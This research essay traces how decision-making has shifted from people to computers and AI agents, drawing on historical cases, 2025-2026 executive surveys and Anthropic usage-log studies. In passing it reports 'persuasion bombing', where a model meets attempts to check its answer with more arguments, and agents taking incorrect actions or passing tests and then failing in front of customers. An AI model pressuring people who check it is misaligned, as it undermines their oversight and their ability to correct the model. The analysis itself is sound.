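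In *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization*, the management writer Peter Drucker thought that few predictions had failed as fast or as completely as the forecast that middle management would disappear by 1980. He wrote that just as experts were announcing the end of middle management, it began a boom that lasted twenty years. In a later essay, *Slimming Management's Midriff*, he wrote that the middle layer of many companies had been growing three or four times faster than sales.

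Drucker counted managers, which gives strong evidence against the hourglass but little about who made which decisions. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023), an experimental study of decision aids, notes that far fewer decisions proved programmable than Simon had imagined, but that he was right to expect machines to help with the others. Langlois thinks Simon's 1960 essay held up remarkably well, because its economic argument about which tasks suit machines does not depend on the dates he predicted.

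### Why some firms lost managers and others gained them

Pinsonneault and Kraemer review studies of particular organizations that found changes in opposite directions. Interviews in 19 insurance companies showed that computers had reduced the number of management levels and moved authority upward. But a shoe manufacturer that computerized its merchandising and production planning cut its clerical staff by 17% and increased its managerial staff by more than 22%.

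One explanation for the increases came from 53 US state employment agencies. When computers took routine tasks from the lowest managers, their superiors saw that these managers had time to spare and passed some of their own duties down to them. That freed the superiors to accept duties from the level above them, and so on up the hierarchy. In those agencies, automation at the bottom gave lower managers more authority.

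Pinsonneault and Kraemer suspected that computers' effect on the number of middle managers depended on who controlled the technology. They surveyed 155 city governments for *Middle Management Downsizing* (1997) and found that information technology was associated with fewer middle managers where decision authority was centralized and more where it was decentralized. Top managers who controlled the technology seem to have used it to cut middle managers, while middle managers who controlled it used it to increase their own numbers.

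A survey taken at one point in time cannot show that computers caused either result. Pinsonneault and Kraemer (2002) followed two medium-sized American cities over ten years, conducting 73 interviews, and found that information technology made job cuts easier but did not cause them. All of this evidence comes from cities, which do not face takeovers or competitors. Still, it suggests that anyone forecasting how AI will affect middle managers should first ask who will decide how the organization uses it.

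Where decisions are made also depends on the type of technology. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, tested a prediction from the same line of theory as Ide and Talamàs's model of workers and solvers. The prediction was that a tool that helps someone find an answer on the spot would leave more decisions with that person, while a tool that makes it easier to ask the boss would send more decisions up.

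The study covered roughly 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. For plant managers, the information tool was enterprise resource planning, software that combines a firm's data on orders, stock, production and costs. For production workers, it was computer-aided design and manufacturing software. The communication tool was the data network. A plant manager's autonomy included being able to hire or invest without approval from headquarters, and a worker's included control over the pace of work.

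The results matched the prediction. Firms with better information tools gave both plant managers and workers more autonomy, and each manager supervised more people. Data networks were associated with less autonomy for both groups. Firms that decentralize for other reasons might also buy different software, but the findings held when Bloom and colleagues used differences in telecommunication costs that arose from national regulation and so had little to do with any one firm's plans.

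A language model can work as either kind of tool. It can explain a contract to a plant manager who would otherwise have called headquarters, or condense reports from forty plants so that an executive can make decisions once left to plant managers. This research therefore gives no single prediction about whether AI will move human decisions up or down the hierarchy.

### Reordering stock and granting credit

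Stock replenishment was among the first operational decisions that firms handed over completely to computers. By the mid-1960s, the electrical manufacturer Westinghouse had a computer center that took orders by teletype from more than 100 sales offices. As Klahr and Leavitt describe it, the program found the nearest warehouse with the goods, sent it the shipping papers and printed the invoice. It also used a formula to calculate reorders when stock ran low. Routine orders took less than three seconds to process, and the system replaced clerks, inventory controllers and some of their supervisors.

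In a case described by Myers, a large maker of consumer durables began computerizing the stock of its parts division in 1960. The program eventually ordered about 13,000 types of parts from suppliers and distributed them among 25 depots. People in the supply department kept buying more than 12,000 other types, which sold faster. Fast-selling parts are usually the easiest to forecast, so the company probably left them to people because mistakes would have cost more.

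Control of the inventory moved from the depots to the home office. Depot managers used to know their stock each day because their own clerks kept the records. Under the new system, they sent in cards and waited at least five working days for the totals, which the home office had sooner. The division removed 25 supervisory positions at the depots and created three at the home office. This change and a later centralization of accounting together cut 460 jobs in the field and added 210 at headquarters.

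The program also depended on people recording the facts correctly. During one count, a worker called out "two thousand one" and his colleague wrote down 20001, which added 18,000 nonexistent parts to the depot's records. An ordering formula would have used the wrong figure in its calculations.

Myers inferred that computers centralize management, since senior managers design the systems that their subordinates must follow. Zannetos and Sertel (1970), in *Computerized Management Information Systems and Organizational Structures*, objected that senior managers have always decided how a firm is organized, even when they decentralize it, so no firm could ever count as decentralized by Myers's test. They preferred to ask how much judgment a unit still has in pursuing its objectives. The depots had also lost autonomy by that test, because a manager who learns about his stock a week late has little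 left to decide.

Computers could also remove a layer of approval from decisions that people still made. Another study that Myers summarizes covered eight large companies and found no clear trend toward centralization. In banking, it found that senior officials had stopped reviewing certain investment decisions because the analysts could now rely on computer data. As in the invoice example, the firm had dropped a human check, but the authority went to the more junior analysts instead of a machine.

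Consumer credit took longer to automate. Bill Fair and Earl Isaac, who founded the firm now called FICO, sold their first credit scoring system in 1958. A scorecard assigns points based on facts such as an applicant's years in a job or past missed payments, and lenders use the total to estimate how likely the applicant is to repay. *A survey of credit and behavioural scoring* (Thomas, 2000) explains that credit cards made automation hard to avoid in the late 1960s, because banks received more applications than they could afford to pay people to judge. Lenders also found that the scores predicted default better than their staff did, and some saw defaults fall by half or more.

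Mortgage decisions were automated later than credit card decisions, because each loan was larger and the paperwork less uniform. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from American lenders, introduced systems that assessed applications automatically. Applications that the software did not clear went to human underwriters. This order fits the review-cost calculation, in which a firm first stops reviewing the decisions where errors cost the least.

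A lender that uses scores this way typically approves applicants above one cutoff, rejects those below another, and has staff examine the cases in between. Employees can sometimes override a score, and in 1997 the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told bank examiners to look at how lenders tracked overrides. Statisticians choose the weights, and managers responsible for credit policy choose the cutoffs.

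Those managers gained control that their predecessors lacked. A branch that employed twenty loan officers used to have, in effect, twenty lending policies. With a scorecard, a manager who raises the cutoff from 620 to 640 turns away every applicant who scores in between, starting that day. Scoring took thousands of operational decisions away from loan officers, but a person still made the managerial decision about the cutoff, and that decision became more powerful.

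### Computers in the executive suite

Top managers used computers mostly as sources of information. In the 1970s researchers began building decision support systems, which let a manager compare plans or ask what would happen if costs or sales changed. Executive information systems followed in the 1980s, putting key figures on a senior manager's screen along with access to the details behind them.

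For some time, it was unusual for top executives to use computers directly. *The CEO Goes On-Line* (Rockart and Treacy, 1982) drew on 16 companies in which at least one of the three top officers regularly used computer-based information directly. The aircraft maker Lockheed-Georgia began building one of the best-known systems for executives in 1978. George Houdeshel and Hugh Watson (1987) report that it came to offer about 700 displays to 30 top executives and 40 operating managers, and that by 1985 the average user looked at 5.5 displays a day. Because this system was successful, use elsewhere was probably lighter.

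An executive who looked at five or six screens a day handed over few decisions. Of the four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish, these systems gathered information and did some of the analysis, while the executive still chose and acted. The systems could still influence strategy by directing executives' attention. Klahr and Leavitt thought that identifying the problem was the hard part of a top manager's job, and whoever picked the 700 displays had some say in which problems the executives noticed. But when an executive used the figures only to justify a choice he had already made, the system had no influence on the decision.

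This sequence fits the bottom-up order fairly well at the lower end. The parts division let a program order stock about twenty years before executive information systems came into use, and those systems never had the authority to commit the firm to anything.

### When a rule replaces the caseworker

Governments also automated operational decisions, and the people affected could not switch to another provider. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis (2002) described this change with two Dutch examples, student grants and traffic fines. In what they call a street-level bureaucracy, an official handles each case and has some discretion in how to apply the rules. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the official works through the case on a computer that narrows the choices. In a system-level bureaucracy, the computer decides nearly all cases, and the staff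 design the system, answer questions from the public and deal with objections.

Bovens and Zouridis argued that officials' discretion moves to the people who turn the law into software. For example, a law might give a larger grant to students who live away from home. An official could once decide whether a particular student who spent four nights a week with her parents qualified. A program needs an exact rule, so a designer has to decide for every student at once, probably without meeting any of them. Parliament may never discuss the designer's rule, although it affects more people than any official's judgment did.

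One proposal was for agencies to publish the rules built into their systems so that others could examine them. Some current laws give people a right to human review of an automated decision, but a reviewer who corrects one student's grant does not necessarily change the rule that produced it.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is an example of how automated decisions can go wrong. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used it to find people who had supposedly received too much in welfare payments. The central calculation was simple division and did not involve a language model. The system spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year and compared the result with the income the person had reported every two weeks while on benefits.

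Someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lose her job, and correctly report no income while receiving benefits in the second half. Averaging her earnings over the whole year would assign A$1,000 to each two-week period, so she would appear to have hidden A$13,000. If she could not produce old payslips to correct the figure, the government could demand money she did not owe.

When it approved a settlement in 2021, the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

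The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) traced the error to people well above the caseworkers. In 2014, lawyers in the social services department had advised that the law did not allow debts calculated this way, but the proposal that later went to the cabinet indicated that no new legislation was needed. Before the scheme, compliance officers could ask employers for pay records and judge the evidence. The scheme shifted the burden of proof to welfare recipients. Officials made this policy change through an operational process, without asking parliament to change the law.

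In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the software had less authority. From 2013, a risk model trained on past cases helped the tax administration choose which benefit claims its officials should examine. The Dutch data protection authority found that the model had used applicants' Dutch or non-Dutch nationality as a risk indicator, and in 2021 it fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory processing of nationality data.

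Officials, not the model, decided whether to stop a family's benefits. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reports that the officials were not told why the model had given a claim a high score, which made it hard for them to disagree with it. They also applied the law so strictly that a small mistake or a missing payment could force parents to repay a whole year's benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. Courts upheld this reading of the law until 2019.

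A parliamentary inquiry called the result an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. The state has since recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000. Much of the harm would have occurred without the model, since people chose the strict rule and also investigated families because of tips and suspicions about whole groups. The model's role was to direct scrutiny, and its output was formally only advice.

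### What computers left to people

In these cases, computers took over operational decisions first and mostly did not move on to higher-level ones. Over several decades, they came to make more kinds of operational decisions, from stock orders to loans and fines, while people went on setting budgets, cutoffs and strategy. Fewer people set the rules for the automated decisions, and each rule affected more cases.

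Langlois argues that the stall happened because automated processes work well only when their inputs are predictable. Organizations therefore surround them with people who turn messy situations into inputs the process can use. A doctor, for example, turns a patient's account into a diagnosis that a pharmacist can act on, and a professor turns an essay into a grade that a registrar can record. Langlois calls this buffering, and much of it happens in management too. The depot worker with his count and the underwriter with an unusual mortgage application were both buffering.

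Systems that handle language can do some of this buffering. They can read a supplier's letter explaining why an invoice is too high, or a borrower's account of an irregular income. Simon expected executives to keep handling employee grievances because computers would be relatively bad at it, but that work is largely reading and writing. If machines can deal with the exceptions, the boundary between automated routine and human judgment, which held for sixty years, may not hold at any level.

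Langlois expected people to keep such work even if machines became able to do it, because he thought building a narrow machine for each well-defined task would remain more economical. That argument is weaker when a firm can rent one general model and use it for invoices, complaints and acquisition research. Developers bear the enormous cost of building the model once, and each further use costs the firm little, even for tasks too rare to have justified their own program. Firms choose factory locations infrequently, which helped keep computers out of that decision in 1965, but infrequency is much less of a barrier to asking a chatbot.

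The stakes have not changed in the same way. The parts division kept buyers for its fast sellers even though a formula existed. A firm with an AI that can judge a mortgage or an acquisition may keep people in charge of those decisions for similar reasons.

Language models could also change who holds the discretion that Bovens and Zouridis traced to designers. The designer of a scorecard or a benefits program has to state the rule exactly, and someone else can then read it, as the Australian courts eventually did with income averaging. A manager can tell a language model to "approve reasonable claims" and leave it to decide what is reasonable in each case. The manager has then set a policy without deciding what it means, and its meaning depends partly on how another company trained the model.

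## What firms and executives say in surveys

Since 2025, consulting firms, news outlets and economists have asked thousands of executives how their organizations use AI in decisions. These surveys are the broadest evidence on how extensively firms use language models and agents, but their results vary widely. In one 2026 survey, 41% of leaders said their organizations let AI agents make or approve important business decisions. In another that year, almost no firm let an agent do anything except look up information.

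### What firms let AI agents do

For its first Trust in Agentic AI survey, published on December 3, 2026, the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) worked with the research firm Oxford Economics to question 1,754 senior business and government leaders. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that agents did lower-risk internal work at 83% of the organizations and customer-facing tasks at 60%. Agents could make or approve "material business decisions" at 41%, start financial transactions at 21%, and sign and execute contracts at 19%.

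Using agents for internal or customer-facing work could mean only taking their advice, whereas letting them decide, pay or sign is closer to delegating authority. Firms were much readier to use agents for low-risk work than to let them spend money, which fits the idea that firms delegate first where mistakes do the least harm. Only about a fifth of organizations let agents start any payment, even though paying an invoice is an operational decision. The stakes explain this better than the level of the decision does, because someone who tricks a payment system can take far more than the value of one invoice.

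The 41% figure is harder to interpret. It implies that at least 20% of the organizations let agents make or approve material decisions but don't let them start a payment. Such an agent might set prices, or give one of several approvals needed for a large expense. In accounting, an error is material if it could change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts, but executives may use the word more loosely. The German release from EY uses *wesentlich*, which is both the auditors' term and an everyday word for "significant". A $20,000 refund and a factory closure could both qualify, so the figure could include decisions at any level and doesn't show how many organizations have delegated strategy.

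"Starting" a transaction is also ambiguous, because an agent might prepare a payment that a person then releases. EY separately asked whether leaders were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval. Among the 6% of leaders whose organizations could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them, 54% were willing, compared with 33% of the rest. Overall, about 34% were willing, well above the 21% whose agents could start transactions, so willingness is a poor guide to what firms have already permitted.

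Some of the agents' authority was real. Among organizations that had seen an agent take an incorrect action and lacked the full set of controls, 62% told EY they had prevented every such action from taking effect. Most of the others had presumably let at least one mistake through. EY did not ask how serious the mistakes were.

*Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), by the payments news and research company PYMNTS, describes a May 2026 survey of 60 senior technology executives at US companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. Every wholesaler, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms limited AI agents to looking up information. Another 5% of retailers let agents act with a person's approval, and 15% of construction firms gave agents no access. No company fully allowed agents to act on their own.

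These percentages fit groups of about 20 companies per industry, so the 5% would be a single retailer. But chance can't explain the gap with EY, even in a sample this small. If 21% of such companies let agents start payments, a random sample of 60 would include at most one of them only about once in 80,000 tries. The surveys must have reached different kinds of firms or asked different questions. PYMNTS covered only industries that deal in goods, and it describes the wholesalers' answer as the access they "would grant", so some executives may have been stating a policy for agents they did not yet have.

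Wholesalers in the PYMNTS survey used AI in 35 of the 75 tasks that PYMNTS tracked, and 75% of them used it to generate contracts and proposals. These firms used AI widely in their operational work but gave it hardly any authority over that work, since a person still has to sign a draft contract.

Approving production changes, which are updates to software that customers or staff already use, is a frequent operational decision at firms that write their own software. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that the share of firms in VentureBeat's surveys that let AI agents make these changes without human review, or planned to, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. Both figures exclude firms that do not deploy autonomous agents.

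The drop does not show that any firm took authority away from its agents, because the figures combine current permissions with plans for the next year. In August, 32% already let some low-risk changes go live after passing automated tests alone, and 24% were building systems to allow it. The respondents also differed each month, and all were VentureBeat readers or panel members who chose to take part. More of the August group had the final say over buying AI, but the share fell among those buyers too, from 88% to 61%. Few companies rewrite their release policies in a month, so part of the drop probably reflects the change in respondents.

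The share of respondents expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%. They had good reason to be cautious about relying on automated tests alone. Of those whose organizations tested AI before deploying it, 61% said that within the past year an agent or AI feature had passed internal tests and then failed in front of customers.

HFS Research's *Autonomy requires trust in AI*, produced with the business services company Genpact, gives results between those of EY and PYMNTS. It draws on a 2026 survey of 545 senior executives at very large companies. When asked for the highest level of autonomy they were comfortable with, 14% chose none, 34% assisted execution and 29% supervised autonomy. Another 22% were comfortable letting agents act autonomously within one domain or more broadly. An AI leader at a large retail bank told HFS, "We keep saying we want agents,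 but what we actually approve are better assistants." An executive at another financial firm said hesitation began when a system could do something that nobody could quietly reverse.

In the HFS survey, more companies had ambitions for agents than had executives comfortable with them. Thirty-four percent of the companies had deployed or were developing agents that could carry out multi-step processes, coordinate work across departments, or work with other agents toward a complex goal. At the rest, the most advanced systems were recommendation tools, writing assistants and bots for simple repetitive tasks.

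Delegation to AI has probably grown quickly. Tech Brew's *Trust is the biggest obstacle to adopting AI agents, EY finds* (2025) reports on an April 2025 EY survey of 500 senior leaders, in which 34% had begun trying agents and 14% had fully implemented them. In September 2026, EY (2026) published a poll of 202 senior AI decision-makers at large US public companies, 91% of which used agents. Of those users, 85% said some of their systems worked without real-time human involvement. The samples differ too much to give a growth rate, and "without real-time human involvement" is an easy standard to meet, one that the 1960s program that ordered parts for 25 depots would have met.

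### Advice to executives

The consulting company Capgemini has published the most detailed survey of AI advice to top executives, *Inside the C-Suite* (Capgemini Research Institute, 2026). In August and September 2025, the institute asked 500 top executives, including 100 chief executives, about strategic decisions such as entering a market, making a major investment or buying a company. Their organizations had annual revenues of more than $10 billion.

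In strategic decisions, 17% of the executives surveyed used AI actively, meaning as standard practice at several stages. Another 42% used it selectively, in isolated decisions, and 31% were only experimenting. The share using AI in strategy was therefore 17%, 59% or 90%, depending on what counts as use. Active use was expected to reach 38% within one to three years.

Fewer executives used AI in group meetings. Only 7% actively used it in all of them, and 23% used it in some. Boards and executive committees settle many strategic decisions in such meetings, so an executive's private use of AI may not affect the outcome.

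The institute also defined AI broadly enough to include older machine learning, such as a dashboard that predicts quarterly earnings. For financial investments, 76% of executives used these older tools and only 28% used generative AI or agents. For strategic direction, 43% used older tools and 75% used generative AI or agents. Some of the use Capgemini reports therefore continues the executive information systems of the 1980s. But executives do seem to be using the newer models for decisions about strategic direction, where older tools have less data to work with.

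Even so, 70% of the executives used AI in their decision-making mainly for research and analysis or for help with emails, notes and documents. Only 29% used it mainly to develop or challenge their strategic thinking. Using AI to edit an email does not amount to consulting it about strategy, though an AI summary can still influence a decision by leaving something out.

Few executives expected to delegate strategic decisions to AI. Only 1% thought that AI's main role in one to three years would be making decisions without human supervision, and 6% expected it to make them semi-autonomously under supervision. Capgemini interprets the first figure as the share who think AI could make certain strategic decisions on its own, but the question was about AI's primary role. An executive who expected AI to make two decisions alone and advise on fifty others would have chosen an advisory role, so the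 true share could be higher than 1%.

Capgemini also asked what executives tend to do when AI contradicts their judgment:

| Response | Share of executives |
|---|---|
| Share their reasoning with the AI and work toward a better decision | 39% |
| Discuss the recommendation with their team | 27% |
| Have the AI redo the analysis or make a new recommendation | 17% |
| Override the AI | 16% |
| Follow the AI | 1% |

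Capgemini describes the 56% who went back to the AI as collaborating with it, but nobody knows whose view prevailed afterward, so the answers do not measure how much authority the AI actually had. An executive who argues with a chatbot may change its recommendation or be persuaded to accept it. Capgemini cites Harvard research on "persuasion bombing", in which a model responds to attempts to check its answer with more arguments for it.

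The question also applies only to executives who have already formed a view. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an adviser gains real authority when the boss has not evaluated the options herself. Executives who override AI whenever they disagree with it could still follow it on everything they haven't had time to study.

In a larger academic survey, *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues found that more than two thirds of executives regularly used AI, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. According to the February 2026 version of the working paper, the respondents were almost 6,000 chief executives, finance chiefs and other executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. The researchers stratified the sample, drawing firms separately from different groups so that the results would better represent the whole economy.

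Zillman (2026), in *CEOs are mandating that employees use AI. They're hardly using it themselves*, reports that nearly 70% of the executives used AI at work for less than an hour a week, including 28% who never used it and about 40% who used it a little. Another 24% used it for one to five hours and 7% for longer, so most executives made at least some use of AI.

These results may differ from Capgemini's partly because Capgemini surveyed only giant organizations and counted older software. How often people use AI is also a different measure from how long they spend using it. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) draws on questionnaires mailed to the chief executives of German firms in mid-2026. Of the 1,435 firms in its sample, which overrepresents large firms, 67.3% had respondents who used AI daily or several times a week. Someone who consults a chatbot for five minutes every working day is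 a daily user but spends less than half an hour a week on it.

Time spent using AI is also a weak measure of its influence. The appliance firm's chief executive could spend ten minutes getting advice that shapes a $500 million purchase. Executives also receive AI's advice secondhand, and one who has never used a chatbot may still make a decision from a briefing that AI drafted. Richard Goff, chief procurement officer at the insurance broker Willis Towers Watson, told Capgemini that people at his firm used AI individually or through support teams, for example to prepare papers for senior committees, but not yet in live meetings.

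The timing of these surveys gives some support to the idea that, among the newer tools, AI advice came first. In April 2025, only 14% of the leaders EY surveyed had fully implemented agents. By that September, 59% of the executives Capgemini surveyed were using AI at least selectively in strategic decisions. But the two samples were different, and executives who use AI advice may not be influenced by it. Zillman also reports that executives in the United States used AI about as much as employees did, at 1.7 hours a week compared with 1.8. This suggests that AI advice spread through the whole hierarchy instead of starting at the top.

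### Trust by rank and the managerial level

In August 2026, the workplace research and media company Charter surveyed 5,002 US office workers who used AI at work, all at companies with at least 100 employees. Peck (2026), in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, reports that 32.8% of executives, 34.8% of managers and 16.3% of other staff trusted AI more than their own judgment.

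The sample included 503 executives, which gives a margin of error of about four percentage points if they are typical of executives who use AI. The two-point difference between executives and managers could be chance, but the gap between both groups and other staff is far too large for that. Charter also counted vice presidents as executives, and many vice presidents mostly make managerial decisions. The results show a difference between people who manage and people who do not, but they don't show that the most senior executives stand out from other managers.

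Executives who trust AI more than other staff do don't necessarily have poorer judgment. Brian Elliott, who co-wrote Charter's report, told Peck that AI is good at executive summaries but less good at answering the specific questions that other staff more often face. A clerk who knows a supplier's history can see that a chatbot is wrong about an invoice. An executive who asks about an unfamiliar market may have no comparable knowledge, so trusting AI more could be sensible, even though bad advice is then hard to spot.

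The Charter figure seems to contradict Capgemini's finding that only 1% of executives follow AI when it disagrees with them. But Charter asked about trust in general, while Capgemini asked executives how they themselves act in strategic decisions. Few leaders would want to say that they simply follow AI. In Capgemini's survey, chief executives, finance chiefs and operating chiefs expressed less trust in AI than other executives did.

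These surveys contain very little about authority over managerial decisions. EY's "material business decisions" probably include some of them, and Capgemini treated budget changes as strategic. HFS found that 44% of companies expected agents to reduce the number of management layers and 36% expected to eliminate specific roles, but these are forecasts about jobs, not about which decisions AI will make. None of the results show whether software at these firms sets budgets, work shifts or performance ratings without a person's approval, so they cannot test whether managerial decisions are handed to AI first.

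### Why the figures differ

The table sorts the main figures by level and by whether they concern advice or authority. "Mixed" means the survey question does not specify a level.

| Level | Advice or authority | What the figure measures | Share | Survey and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | Unclear | Agents do lower-risk internal work | 83% | EY, in EconoTimes |
| Operational | Advice | Agents may only look up information | 85–100%, by industry | PYMNTS |
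| Operational | Authority, possibly with later approval | Agents can start financial transactions | 21% | EY, in EconoTimes |
| Operational | Authority | Some low-risk software changes go live without human review | 32% of firms with agents | VentureBeat, in Plumb |
| Mixed | Authority, or one approval among several | Agents can make or approve material decisions | 41% | EY, in EconoTimes |
| Mixed | Authority | Agents can sign and execute contracts | 19% | EY, in EconoTimes |
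| Mixed | Comfort with authority | Executives accept autonomy in one domain or more | 22% | HFS Research |
| Managerial | Trust in advice | Managers trust AI above their own judgment | 34.8% | Charter, in Peck |
| Strategic | Trust in advice | Executives trust AI above their own judgment | 32.8% | Charter, in Peck |
| Strategic | Advice | Executives use AI actively in strategic decisions | 17%, plus 42% selectively | Capgemini Research Institute |
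| Strategic | Expected authority | Executives expect AI mainly to make decisions alone in 1–3 years | 1% | Capgemini Research Institute |

The survey results differ partly because the samples include different organizations. In EY's December survey, 99% of respondents reported at least one problem or near miss with an agent in the past year, so almost every organization in the survey must already have had agents. In VentureBeat's August survey, 16% of respondents said their organizations did not deploy autonomous agents at all. EY's percentages are therefore best read as describing organizations that use agents, and the shares among all firms would be lower.

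EY also counted organizations rather than decisions, so a company where one agent approves one type of refund gives the same answer as a company that has handed agents all its purchasing. Even if 21% of organizations let agents start payments, those agents might handle a tiny fraction of all the organizations' payments. The PYMNTS results, in contrast, could understate automation. A firm that limits its agents to looking things up may also have older software that pays thousands of invoices by rule, and its executives may not have thought of that software as an agent.

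Respondents may not know what their own systems can do. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) describes a survey by IBM and Oxford Economics, conducted between April and June 2026, of 1,667 senior executives responsible for AI. Of these executives, 48% said agents could start and complete tasks that span several workflows, but only 61% said their organizations had clearly defined AI decision rights and applied them consistently. If the people in charge of AI are often unsure who may decide what, a finance chief answering survey questions for a whole company is partly guessing.

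Engineers who build agents are better placed to know how the agents work. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) draws on 306 survey responses and 20 in-depth interviews about agents in use. Its business cases include processing insurance claims, helping customer care staff and automating human resources work. These cases are mostly operational, but engineers would see little of a chief executive's private use of a chatbot, so this method would also miss some uses of AI.

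EY, Capgemini, IBM and Genpact all sell services related to AI, so they have a commercial interest in the results of their surveys. A survey in which 41% of organizations delegate material decisions and only 6% have full controls helps promote a firm that advises on controls. This does not mean the numbers are false. A sponsor's influence is more likely to show in the questions it asks and how it labels the results. Capgemini, for example, used "collaborating" to describe executives who only had the AI run its analysis again.

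In an academic survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had had no impact on employment or productivity at their firms in the past three years. In Capgemini's survey, 59% of executives reported noticeable or greater reductions in the time and cost of making decisions. Both can be true, because AI can save an executive time without changing the productivity of a large company. But Capgemini sells AI services, so it has an incentive to publicize these savings.

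Executives may also have reasons to understate their use of AI. Capgemini found that many were uncomfortable disclosing how they used it in decisions, and cites a survey by the software company SAP in which 54% of top executives admitted to hiding their use. Of the executives who preferred not to discuss their use publicly, 72% cited the risk to their reputation if a decision influenced by AI went wrong. An anonymous questionnaire reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, so surveys could underestimate AI's influence on top executives' decisions even as they overstate the authority of AI agents at lower levels.

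All of these surveys record what people say about their use, trust or plans. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) uses a stricter definition of delegation, under which someone must adopt an AI's recommendation or framing in a decision that matters while doing little to verify it, compare alternatives or think it through. Most existing studies don't meet that standard because they measure intentions, willingness or self-reported use instead of observed reliance. Delegation in this sense is close to rubber-stamping, which people are bad at noticing in themselves. A manager who has stopped checking may believe that she still checks, so experiments that measure how often people accept bad advice are more informative on this point.

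Narrow survey questions about AI's authority deserve more weight than broad ones because their answers are easier to check. If a company says its agents cannot start payments, an auditor could compare that claim with the permissions in its payment system. There is no similar way to check whether an executive trusts AI more than himself, or whether a decision was "material" when respondents defined the word themselves.

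## What usage records show, including inside AI companies

Usage logs record what people ask an AI system to do and what it does in response. They can show how much of a task users left to the AI and how often they corrected it, even if those users misremember or want to look careful. If the appliance firm's division head has a language model draft the repair department's budget, the log contains her instructions, the draft and any changes she asked for.

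The log does not record whether she signed the draft, rewrote it by hand or threw it away. The AI company that holds the log usually doesn't know her rank and may have to guess her occupation from the conversation.

The large studies discussed here all cover Claude, Anthropic's AI model, so they describe one company's users. To protect privacy, the researchers typically have an AI model read and categorize each conversation. The results therefore depend on how accurately the model categorizes them.

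### Advice and finished work

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, divides conversations into automation and augmentation. In automated conversations, the user gives Claude a task and does little else except ask for adjustments to the result. In augmented ones, the user and Claude work on the task together. In data from November 2025, Anthropic classified 52% of conversations on Claude.ai, its general chat service, as augmented and 45% as automated. The previous report found slightly more automation than augmentation.

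Anthropic (2026) found that augmentation rose slightly again in February 2026, in a sample of one million conversations (a figure reported by the technology news site The Decoder). Chat users were therefore not handing over steadily more of each task as the models improved. This may be partly because programmers were moving their work to other Claude products, which would have removed some of the most automated tasks from the chat figures.

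Automation in this sense is different from delegated authority. If a manager types "translate this contract" and nothing else, the conversation counts as automated, but the translation has no effect until somebody uses it. The logs don't distinguish advice from delegated authority, so most of what the Economic Index counts as automation could be advice.

For its June 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) also classified conversations by their main output. In ordinary chat and in Cowork, a product for longer tasks, 17% of conversations produced explanations, 15% produced documents or reports, and 11% produced guidance. In work conversations, documents and reports came first at 20%, ahead of explanations at 9% and email drafts at 7%. More than 80% of the conversations that produced guidance were personal, but a work document can also contain advice, as when a board paper recommends a purchase.

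Plans and strategies are the category closest to strategic decisions. About 44% of the conversations that produced them were for work, and those were most often about starting a business or planning content. A founder who asks Claude for a business plan is making a strategic decision, but her conversation is weak evidence of how the directors of an established company make theirs.

For the report, Anthropic also surveyed Claude users and linked about 9,700 of them to their usage data. Managers made up 23% of these respondents, but management accounted for only 4% of Claude sessions. Anthropic thinks managers may be using Claude mostly for other tasks. Managers may also have been more willing than other users to answer the survey. The 4% could understate Claude's influence on managerial decisions. If a manager has Claude summarize sales figures before choosing which team to cut, the session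 might be classified as data analysis.

How much people delegate depends partly on the product. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, its agent for programming, than in chat and Cowork. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, but one human prompt in Claude Code. Different people may choose different tools, so the product may not be the whole cause. Still, a firm that moves its staff from a chatbot to an agent could delegate more without any manager deciding to.

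### Who decides during a task

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures more directly who makes the decisions. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and what code to write.

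On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. For example, an accountant at the appliance firm might ask for a program that finds duplicate invoices. She decides that invoices with the same supplier, date and amount count as duplicates, and Claude decides how the program searches for them.

Planning in this study is not the same as strategy, so this division only resembles the bottom-up order. For example, choosing how to find duplicate invoices is an operational decision, whoever makes it. The study also counts all decisions equally, so choosing how to fix a minor bug counts as much as choosing what product to build.

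Claude took an average of about ten actions per prompt, such as reading a file or running a command. The average was about eight when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

People who knew more about a task left more of it to Claude. Each prompt led to about five actions in a typical session with a novice and 12 in one with an expert. The gap is smaller among people in similar occupations doing similar work, where each step up the study's five-point scale of expertise goes with 9% more actions, or about 41% more from bottom to top. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss loses real authority when she knows too little to judge a proposal. These experts, by contrast, presumably delegated more because they could describe exactly what they wanted and notice when the result was wrong. So a long chain of actions without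 a human instruction is weak evidence that the person has lost control.

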